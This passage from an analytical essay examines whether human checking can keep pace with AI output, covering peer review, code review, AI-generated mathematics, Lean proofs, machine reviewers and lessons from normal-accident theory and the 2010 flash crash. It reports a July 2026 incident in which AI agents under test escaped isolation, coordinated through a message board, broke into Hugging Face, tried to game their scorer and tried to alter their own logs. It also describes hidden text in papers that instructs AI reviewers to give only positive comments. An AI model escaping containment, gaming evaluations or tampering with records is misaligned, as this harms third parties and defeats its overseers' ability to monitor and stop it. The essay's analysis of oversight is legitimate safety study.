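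An alternative is to recruit more reviewers, which one large conference did quickly. AAAI-26, the 2026 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. The organizers tripled the programme committee to 28,000 people, so submissions per member fell by a third.

In this case, reviewing capacity clearly grew faster than the load. But if the committee tripled in a year, at least two-thirds of its members had not served the year before, and they may not have judged papers as well as the returning members. A conference can also ask everyone who submits a paper to review a few, so that the number of reviewers rises with the number of authors. This stops working when the same authors each submit more papers, which AI makes easy. Organizers would then run short of reviewers, much as Lem described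 research running short of recruits.

That problem has already reached arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators there check that a submission is on topic and meets basic standards, but they don't judge whether it is correct. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The doubling time for monthly submissions fell from about seven and a half years in the first period to about two years in the second. The recent growth is far faster than the long-run growth of published science, and it appears first on a preprint site because posting a paper there is quick. The latest month also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

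IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting every submitter to two papers a month and three under consideration at once. Submissions in artificial intelligence had grown more than sixfold in two years, according to the article. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a small number of authors were submitting many poor papers and delaying good ones by days or weeks.

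A rule like this reduces the load without adding any capacity to check. It is also easy to get around, because the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper. An astrophysicist writing on the blog telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Five co-authors could still post ten papers a month between them. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its tools and procedures. The limit followed a harsher rule in May, when arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who leave clear signs that they never checked what a machine wrote, such as invented references (ETV Bharat, 2026). That rule returns the work of checking to the author, who is best placed to do it. But it can only catch careless people, since an author can delete the invented references without checking anything else.

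### Code that fewer people read

Programmers have an advantage over journal editors because a faulty program often fails soon after people start using it. Even so, most companies ask a colleague to review each proposed change, called a pull request, before merging it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then AI had written about 90 per cent of them.

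The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Receiving a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |

For every 100 pull requests before the order, the company later had 310. People had commented on 39 of the 100 and later commented on about 65 of the 310, so they were doing more careful checking than before, even though the share they commented on fell. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

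The usual signs of trouble did not appear. The merge rate fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. One possible explanation is that the company had been reviewing more than it needed to, and machines caught most of what people used to catch. In support of this, AI-written changes went through no more rounds of revision than others, and developers were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature.

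On the other reading, the flat rates are poor evidence of quality because checking became weaker at the same time. Suppose 2 per cent of changes are faulty and people notice and undo half of them. The company then reverts 1 per cent of its changes. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 4 per cent and people notice only a quarter of them, the company still reverts 1 per cent, but unnoticed faults rise from 1 to 3 per cent of all changes. Bug fixes per developer also rose more than pull requests as a whole, 2.6-fold against 1.8-fold at April 2026 levels of usage. He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones made by AI.

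As He and colleagues conclude, the data rule out a sudden drop in quality large enough for people to notice. They don't rule out a slow build-up of faults, or of code that works but that nobody understands well enough to change. Incident records and the cost of later changes would show whether either had happened, but the study had neither. It also covers only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

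Evidence from open-source software suggests that whether code gets reviewed depends more on how people work than on whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with it. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, so that the busiest did not dominate. Among heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. A few very productive people can therefore account for much of the code that nobody else reviews.

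The other open-source studies disagree about how closely people review code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI help closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of normal practice. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. These findings can both be true if reviewers skip many changes and spend extra time on those they do read.

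The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. At the top of that range, developers did about 2.2 times as much coding per release as they did without AI. Testing and approval may be holding back the rest, which would mean that checking still limits what is released. Much of the extra code may also not have been worth releasing. Either way, less new technology reaches the public than the amount of machine-written code suggests.

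### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians had much less time to adapt. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

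Checking them takes far longer. If a specialist needed one working week for each manuscript, the whole set would take about 14 years of full-time work. Experts usually take months or years to check a major result, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and only a handful of people in the world may be able to judge some of these manuscripts. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even the 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

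The first problems appeared within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign and revised 14 others. The wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI told Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, that it had found the problems in its own audit. But a later article, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), credits outside experts with finding them.

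Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is 2.4 per cent, which is only a minimum for the error rate because hardly anyone could have read the others in a day. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The withdrawn manuscripts also show why a small error rate can matter. Mathematicians build on earlier theorems, so a mistake can spread to results that are otherwise correct. If each of 20 theorems has a 99 per cent chance of being right and the last one depends on all the others, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. People could safely accept all 20 only if they checked each one with much better than 99 per cent reliability.

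Some manuscripts were also hard to follow. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague looked up one of his favourite problems and could not understand the paper. He told her he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the papers he saw, and noticed they cited other mathematicians better.

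OpenAI consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, about how to publish the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the panel had confirmed them, but the panel denied this. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported that the panel's involvement did not validate the results and that mathematicians still had to examine them.

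A week before the release, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) had identified the underlying difficulty. Mathematicians expect a paper's authors to understand its argument, verify it and take responsibility for it. Someone can now prompt a machine to produce an argument without being able to do any of these things. Authors used to be the first to check their papers, and were often the most thorough. If nobody does this checking, referees face more papers, each in worse shape.

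### What a Lean proof certifies

OpenAI published many of the results with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Someone translates the theorem and its definitions into Lean, then writes the proof in steps small enough for the computer to check. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed logical rules.

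An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean flags it. Quartz (2026) reported that the ten earlier proofs OpenAI released in August had no such gaps. A complete Lean proof is very strong evidence that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions it uses. Lean would have exposed the wrong sign immediately. Neither fatigue nor an impressive writing style affects the kernel's check.

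A reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has published an accepted proof. If a translator mistakenly defined "prime" to include every odd number, the proof would be trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept that proof, but the actual conjecture would remain unproved. Real mistranslations are harder to spot. When Lean works with the whole numbers from zero upwards, it treats 3 − 5 as 0, and a translator who forgets this may state a different theorem from the one intended. A reader also has to look for added axioms, since an author can prove any statement by assuming it as an axiom.

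Lean also does not test whether a theorem is new, important or properly credited, and it does not help anyone understand why the theorem is true. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has long promoted Lean, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in or near his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean check.

Even so, formal proof can greatly reduce the work of checking. For the ten August results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that someone checking the translation has to read 12 statements instead of 249 pages. The saving depends on how familiar the definitions are. An expert may need a few minutes for a statement that uses only standard concepts from a library many mathematicians have tested, but if the statement relies on 50 new definitions written by a machine, the expert has to read those too.

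Machines can also do the translation. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalize and verify it. If that ratio were typical, a company could add a Lean proof to each result in about a fifth of the time it took to find the result. Checking could then realistically keep pace with production in mathematics.

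Companies would have to want to do it, though. In late November, according to Infobae, the repository still had Lean proofs for only about 42 per cent of the main results. Sutherland is mainly worried about the results without them. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The company would have lost little except time, and mathematicians could have started with the results that needed the least checking.

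Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard later in October. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommended that formal proof should supplement existing practice and that experts in each subject should guide the libraries of formal definitions. Expert guidance is sensible because human judgement now matters most in the definitions. They also warned that many of their proposals might temporarily increase the burden on university staff.

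Few other fields can use this remedy. Engineers have formally proved that some small, critical software systems meet their specifications, but writing a complete specification is often harder than writing the program. Clinical trials have no equivalent, because a computer cannot derive from axioms that the nurses recorded the right doses.

### Machine reviewers

Where formal proof is impossible, people can ask an AI system for its opinion. In the largest trial so far, at AAAI-26, an AI system took less than a day to write one clearly labelled review of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. In a survey, authors and committee members rated these reviews above human ones for technical accuracy and suggestions for further research. The reviews contained no scores, and people still decided which papers to accept.

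The survey shows that readers found the reviews useful, but not how many errors the reviews missed, because nobody notices the comment that a reviewer should have made and didn't. *Organization Science* had a much worse experience with reviews that its human referees had written with AI. More than 30 per cent of the journal's reviews showed some AI involvement, and these were harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data and methods. The difference is probably because AAAI built a system with several stages of checking, while a busy referee may simply paste a paper into a chatbot.

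AI can also check the reviewers. In a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, another large AI conference, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues used an AI system to comment privately on vague or mistaken reviews. About 27 per cent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. Reviewers could ignore bad advice, so the system's mistakes did little damage.

Tests with known errors are more informative than surveys. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Guijin Son and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. The best system, OpenAI's o3, found 21 per cent of them, and only 6 per cent of the problems it reported were among the known errors. Several generations of models have appeared since, so current systems probably do better, especially in mathematics.

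Human reviewers were missing most errors long before AI began to write papers. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight deliberate weaknesses into a medical paper and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. The papers and errors differed from those used to test machines, so the results don't show whether people or machines review better. They do show that a machine need not be very accurate to be worth adding.

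How much work a machine reviewer saves depends on how many false alarms it raises as well as how many errors it finds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and the machine catches 80 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of the sound papers. People then have to check 135 papers instead of 1,000, of which 40 are faulty and 95 are sound, and ten faulty papers get through. A journal might gladly accept that, but an aircraft manufacturer could not accept ten missed faults in flight software.

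Adding a second machine reviewer helps less than it seems to, because both may miss the same errors. Two reviewers that each miss 20 per cent of errors would together miss only 4 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but still 20 per cent if they missed the same ones. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of test questions. The risk of shared errors is greatest when a company uses the same model to write and review its code.

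Authors who know that a machine will read their work can also cause errors deliberately. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 papers from 14 institutions with instructions to AI reviewers, such as an order to give only positive comments, hidden from people in white text or tiny type. Rui Ye and colleagues had already found in *Are We There Yet?* (2024) that hidden text could greatly raise the ratings AI reviewers gave. They estimated that manipulating 5 per cent of reviews could push 12 per cent of papers out of the top 30 per cent.

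A journal can easily stop this trick by removing invisible text before a machine reads the paper. A more lasting problem is that anyone with access to the model that the journal uses can test a thousand versions of a paper on it overnight and submit the one that gets the best review, which may be no more accurate than the original. Nobody could test a paper on a human referee this way.

A model's opinion of a proof also needs checking. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile October results and got the reply that the proof was "a serious hallucination". Either the manuscript or the reply was badly wrong, and a mathematician would still have to read the proof to find out which.

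People can check a machine reviewer by sampling its work. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen papers that it has approved and find no serious errors, the true error rate is very probably below 1 per cent. A sample of about 300 is enough whether the machine has approved ten thousand papers or three million. But an error rate just under 1 per cent would still leave nearly 30,000 faulty papers among three million, and a sample of 300 will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in a million. Sampling therefore works well when faults are common and individually small, but it gives little protection against a single disastrous one. It also requires experts who have done enough of the work themselves to recognize a mistake.

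## Does failing to understand a system mean losing control of it?

People who check only a sample of machines' work come to rely on far more than they have examined, and therefore on systems that nobody fully understands. This lack of understanding can occur separately from two other conditions, that nobody can intervene in time and that switching the system off would do too much harm. Many forecasters conflate the three when they treat the loss of full understanding as the point where control ends.

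### Using what nobody understands

Doctors had prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before the British pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Around 1980, American researchers linked the drug to Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that damages the brain and liver, mostly in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Although nobody knew exactly how aspirin contributed to the disease, doctors told parents to stop giving it to sick children, and reported cases in the United States fell from 555 in 1980 to a few dozen a year by the end of the decade. People could control the danger without fully understanding it because they could see the harm and had other painkillers.

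Engineers understand airbags well, but an airbag inflates in about 30 milliseconds, too fast for a driver to correct it. Engineers instead decide in advance how hard an impact must be to trigger the airbag. A city's water engineers understand the supply and have hours to deal with most faults, but they cannot turn it off for a month. Only one of the conditions holds in each example, and people remain in control.

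Stopping a system doesn't require understanding it. A shopper who sees a scarf caught in an escalator can press the red button without knowing anything about the motor. People can intervene in time if they can notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm is done. They do need to understand the system to restart it safely, because a mechanic who restarts the escalator without finding the fault may repeat the accident.

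The less people understand a system, the longer they may have to keep it off while they look for a fault. If a factory loses $1 million for every idle day, a fault that takes two days to find costs $2 million, and one that takes 200 days costs $200 million. Poor understanding can therefore weaken control by making the system more expensive to stop.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their staff are. He began with Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a relief valve in the reactor's cooling system stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They concluded from another instrument that the system held too much water,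 so they cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before someone shut a backup valve, and about half of the reactor core melted.

Perrow traced such accidents to two properties. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means each step follows quickly from the last, with little room to pause or improvise. The table gives some of his examples.

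| | Tightly coupled | Loosely coupled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex interactions | Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, aircraft | Universities, research companies |
| Simple interactions | Dams, railways | Assembly lines, post offices |

The two properties require contradictory styles of management. Operators who face an unfamiliar combination of faults need the freedom to work it out on the spot. But in a tightly coupled plant, everyone has to follow a centrally set procedure at once, because one improvised step can ruin the next. Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts, and therefore more ways for parts to interact.

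He weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against what would be lost by doing without it, and recommended giving up nuclear weapons and nuclear power while keeping aircraft and chemical plants. He didn't conclude that people were helpless, and his advice only makes sense if they can still switch a system off and manage without it.

### The reply from high-reliability research

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that seemed to manage what Perrow thought impossible. Perrow had worked mainly from accident records, but the Berkeley researchers watched people doing their normal work in air traffic control centres, at an electricity company with a nuclear plant, and on US Navy aircraft carriers.

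An aircraft carrier's crew lands jets about a minute apart on a short, moving deck, and many of the sailors are about 20 years old and new to the job. The researchers found that authority shifted with the workload. Officers gave orders by rank in quiet periods, but when the deck was busy, whoever knew most about a problem dealt with it, and even the most junior sailor could halt a landing if they saw danger. The crew could thus combine centrally set drills with local judgement, two things Perrow had thought contradictory.

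This research may suffer from selection bias, since the three researchers chose organizations with good records. A carrier can also wave off a jet and let it circle, which makes its operations less tightly coupled. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that Perrow's fitted better. In one of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. Perrow's supporters can cite this case because a safety device nearly caused a disaster, but his critics can also cite it because the officer stepped in in time.

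Air travel is better evidence for the critics. Perrow put aircraft in his most dangerous group, yet Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that the risk of death fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Perrow could reply that he called accidents inevitable, not frequent, but almost any record that included an accident would fit that claim. Airlines learn from many thousands of flights a day, while the operators of a new system that could cause a catastrophe on its first failure have no such record.

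### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion in market value was temporarily lost, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Prices had already been falling that day because of worries about European debt.

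The sharp fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large companies. At 2.32 pm an investment firm began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that targeted a selling rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast computer traders bought many of the contracts and from 2.41 began selling them again, largely to one another. This raised trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster.

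According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the firm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45. All the sellers who meant to reduce their holdings had together sold 80,000, but buyers who meant to keep the contracts had taken only about 50,000. The other 30,000 had no lasting buyer, and the E-mini fell by 5 per cent in the last four and a half minutes.

At 28 seconds past 2.45, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to place new orders. The timing supports this, since the pause came exactly when the contract hit its low for the day, according to IFM, a financial education institute. But CME Group was recommending similar safeguards to other markets, and we can't tell from a single recovery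 whether buyers would have returned anyway.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Many automated traders had withdrawn, so some sell orders met placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and a few shares sold for a cent. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the American market regulators CFTC and SEC, counted more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. Most prices were back near normal by 3 pm.

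A five-second pause helped to stop the crash 148 days before the official explanation appeared. *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010) records that the regulators' staffs published preliminary findings after 12 days and the full report on 1 October.

That explanation did not settle what caused the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini, including on the day of the crash, by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* notes that interactions between algorithms made it hard to isolate any one trader's part, and that an official study of a similar crash in US government bonds, on 15 October 2014, found no clear single cause.

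Nobody understood the 2010 crash while it was happening, and its last seconds were too fast for anyone to stop it by hand. People still had some control over the outcome because they had set a rule in advance for pausing trading. They could also pause it without doing much harm. A five-second pause causes almost no disruption, and American stock exchanges had stayed closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

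Regulators have since added trading halts that apply whether or not anyone can explain a fall. If the S&P 500 drops 7 per cent below the previous day's close, US exchanges stop trading shares for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13 per cent and close for the day at 20 per cent. The index was down about 8.6 per cent at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, so the new rule would have stopped trading. The old rule required a fall of at least 10 per cent in the Dow. A separate rule pauses trading in an individual share for five minutes when its price moves too far too quickly.

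These halts have a mixed record and, as Perrow warned of safety devices, can add to the disturbance. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the 7 per cent rule stopped trading on four days, and the exchanges reopened in an orderly way each time. On 24 August 2015, however, exchanges paused individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds whose holdings were not trading. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, because investors had apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped.

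### Price swings too fast for people

Smaller crashes of this kind are common. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps and falls. They found 18,520 swings, or about 14 per trading day, in which the price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that her king is in checkmate, so many of these swings were over before a trader could have reacted.

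Johnson and colleagues suggest that crowding causes the swings. A program that has to act in milliseconds can consider very little information. In their model, a trader who looks at the last m price movements, each up or down, chooses from 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. With m = 3 there are 16, so 1,600 traders would average 100 per strategy and often buy or sell together. The typical price swing grows in proportion to the number of traders when they greatly outnumber strategies, but only in proportion to the square root of that number when strategies are plentiful. With 100 times as many traders, swings would be 100 times as large in the first case and ten times as large in the second.

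Later studies explain many of the swings more simply. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of cases, with no need for feedback between machines. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted 526 swings in 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Just over a third of the 2021 total came on one day, during a burst of speculation in which American Airlines shares alone had 444. Henrichs and colleagues attribute many swings to brief shortages of standing orders, which human traders can cause as easily as machines.

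Whatever caused these events, most were too fast for people to intervene, but the market as a whole kept working. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* points out that each one directly affected a single company's shares. Exchanges could also change the rules afterwards. Being too slow to intervene is far more dangerous when the first failure does lasting damage.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

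In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards for the test and meant to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and used a shared internal service as a message board.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what happened between 7 and 13 July. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. They most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they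 could trick it.

The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI had an interest in how its response looked, though the report includes several embarrassing details.

| Date, 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test run, which they allow to continue |
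| 5 July | After an outage, staff take the compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | The security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
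| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and begins to contain them |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with picking the attack out of the daily noise. The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on commercial AI models had blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used a model it could run on its own computers. Safety devices had again got in the way, but AI also helped people keep up with other machines, as those who think human capacity grows with the demands on it would expect.

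OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It did not discover that its agents were involved until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after the late-May sighting.

Within hours of one agent finding a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it. But the speed of the attack doesn't explain OpenAI's failure to act in the preceding weeks. On 27 June staff found the test run and judged that they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The signals look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, because a monitoring team also sees many alerts that lead nowhere.

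Perrow's theory explains part of this, because a service for installing software connected agents that OpenAI thought it had separated, an interaction nobody had planned. The high-reliability researchers would probably put more weight on communication. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one team had seen the message board in May, but that the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance. On a well-run carrier, the person who first saw the danger could have stopped the work. OpenAI has since said it will centralize its incident response, which should help warnings reach the right people, provided staff lower down can still stop a test themselves.

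The outage on 4 July also shows the limits of stopping a system without understanding it. Staff took the service offline the next day, fixed the flaw they knew about and restarted the tests two days later. By 8 July the agents had found another route. The market could safely reopen after five seconds in 2010 because the shortage of buyers was temporary, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and tendency to keep trying. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

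The incident adds a difficulty that Perrow did not have to consider. Unlike a stuck valve, some of these agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, though the investigators saw no successful changes to the original transcripts they examined. They also found that the agents' actions only rarely seemed aimed at deceiving people. Even so, an alarm or automatic stop is useful only if the system it monitors cannot tamper with it.

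Nobody knew everything the agents were doing, and people could not have kept up with them during the weekend of the break-in. But people had been able to intervene for weeks beforehand, and they could do without the agents once they decided to switch them off.

### The training pauses of 2026

A company needs an accurate list of its running systems to be sure of shutting them all down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible, along with models derived from it. Staff had reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but on 29 July they shut down another version that they had since found.

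The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. No bank or hospital depended on it, and OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its products. The shutdown shows that people can stop an advanced AI system, but this case was about as easy as possible.

Broader pauses followed. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused training aimed at products for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses were short, and both companies kept selling their existing models. The main downside was probably delay, along with idle staff and computers.

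In September OpenAI went further. After an agent got around internet restrictions during training on the 20th, the company announced that it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that it also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. A company that shelves a release loses sales as well as time, so this is stronger evidence that OpenAI could still stop. But a second pause so soon after the first also suggests that it had restarted before it understood enough.

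OpenAI could act alone because it held every copy of the models. A developer cannot recall a model it has published for anyone to download, such as the one Hugging Face used in its investigation. OpenAI expects that other developers' models, including open ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those its agents showed in July. Competition also makes it harder for one company to act alone, because a long pause may give its rivals time to catch up. Proposals to slow AI development across the industry are meant to address this.

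### When stopping becomes unaffordable

A useful test of control is whether people can do without a system for as long as they need to make it safe. If a hospital can work on paper for only three days and its software takes three weeks to repair, its managers can turn the software off, but they will probably have to turn it back on before anyone has fixed it.

Regulators kept control of the Boeing 737 MAX by grounding it worldwide in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The US grounding lasted 20 months while engineers redesigned the aircraft's flight-control software. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Passengers could still travel because the MAX accounted for fewer than 400 of the world's more than 20,000 airliners. If it had accounted for half of them, governments would have been under great pressure to let it fly sooner.

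Accidental failures can show how dependent people have become on a system. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. An organization can learn how much it depends on a system with less disruption by deliberately switching it off for a day and recording which services fail, much as Winner proposed.

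The clearest evidence that society had become too dependent on AI to switch it off would be an operator that found a serious fault in a widely used system, had the authority to stop it, and kept it running because stopping would do more harm. A company's reluctance to lose money would not be enough, since it might be able to afford the loss and a government could force it to stop. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a popular model, from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days after they complained. This shows that withdrawing a model can meet resistance from customers, but OpenAI was not facing a safety emergency and customers had other models to use.

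Earlier warning signs would include emergency plans that no longer work without AI, contracts that forbid interruptions, and too few people who can still do the job by hand. If machines gradually replace people in government and the economy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, these signs could appear long before anyone needs to switch a system off. Regulators could look for them by requiring hospitals, banks and electricity companies to report how long they can operate without each AI system and prove it in regular drills.

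## The long-term outcomes

Writers who look centuries ahead ask what kind of society would follow if technology and knowledge outgrew human capacity to handle them. Their answers range from farming villages to a solar system full of machines. Nobody can test these answers yet, but many depend on conditions that people can examine now.

### Lem's Big Game

In "The Big Game", a section of *Summa Technologiae*, Lem treats the information barrier as the second level of a game between Civilization and Nature. On the first level, civilization expands its science. On the second, it can win, draw or lose, and it needs cybernetics to avoid losing. Lem admits other outcomes are possible.

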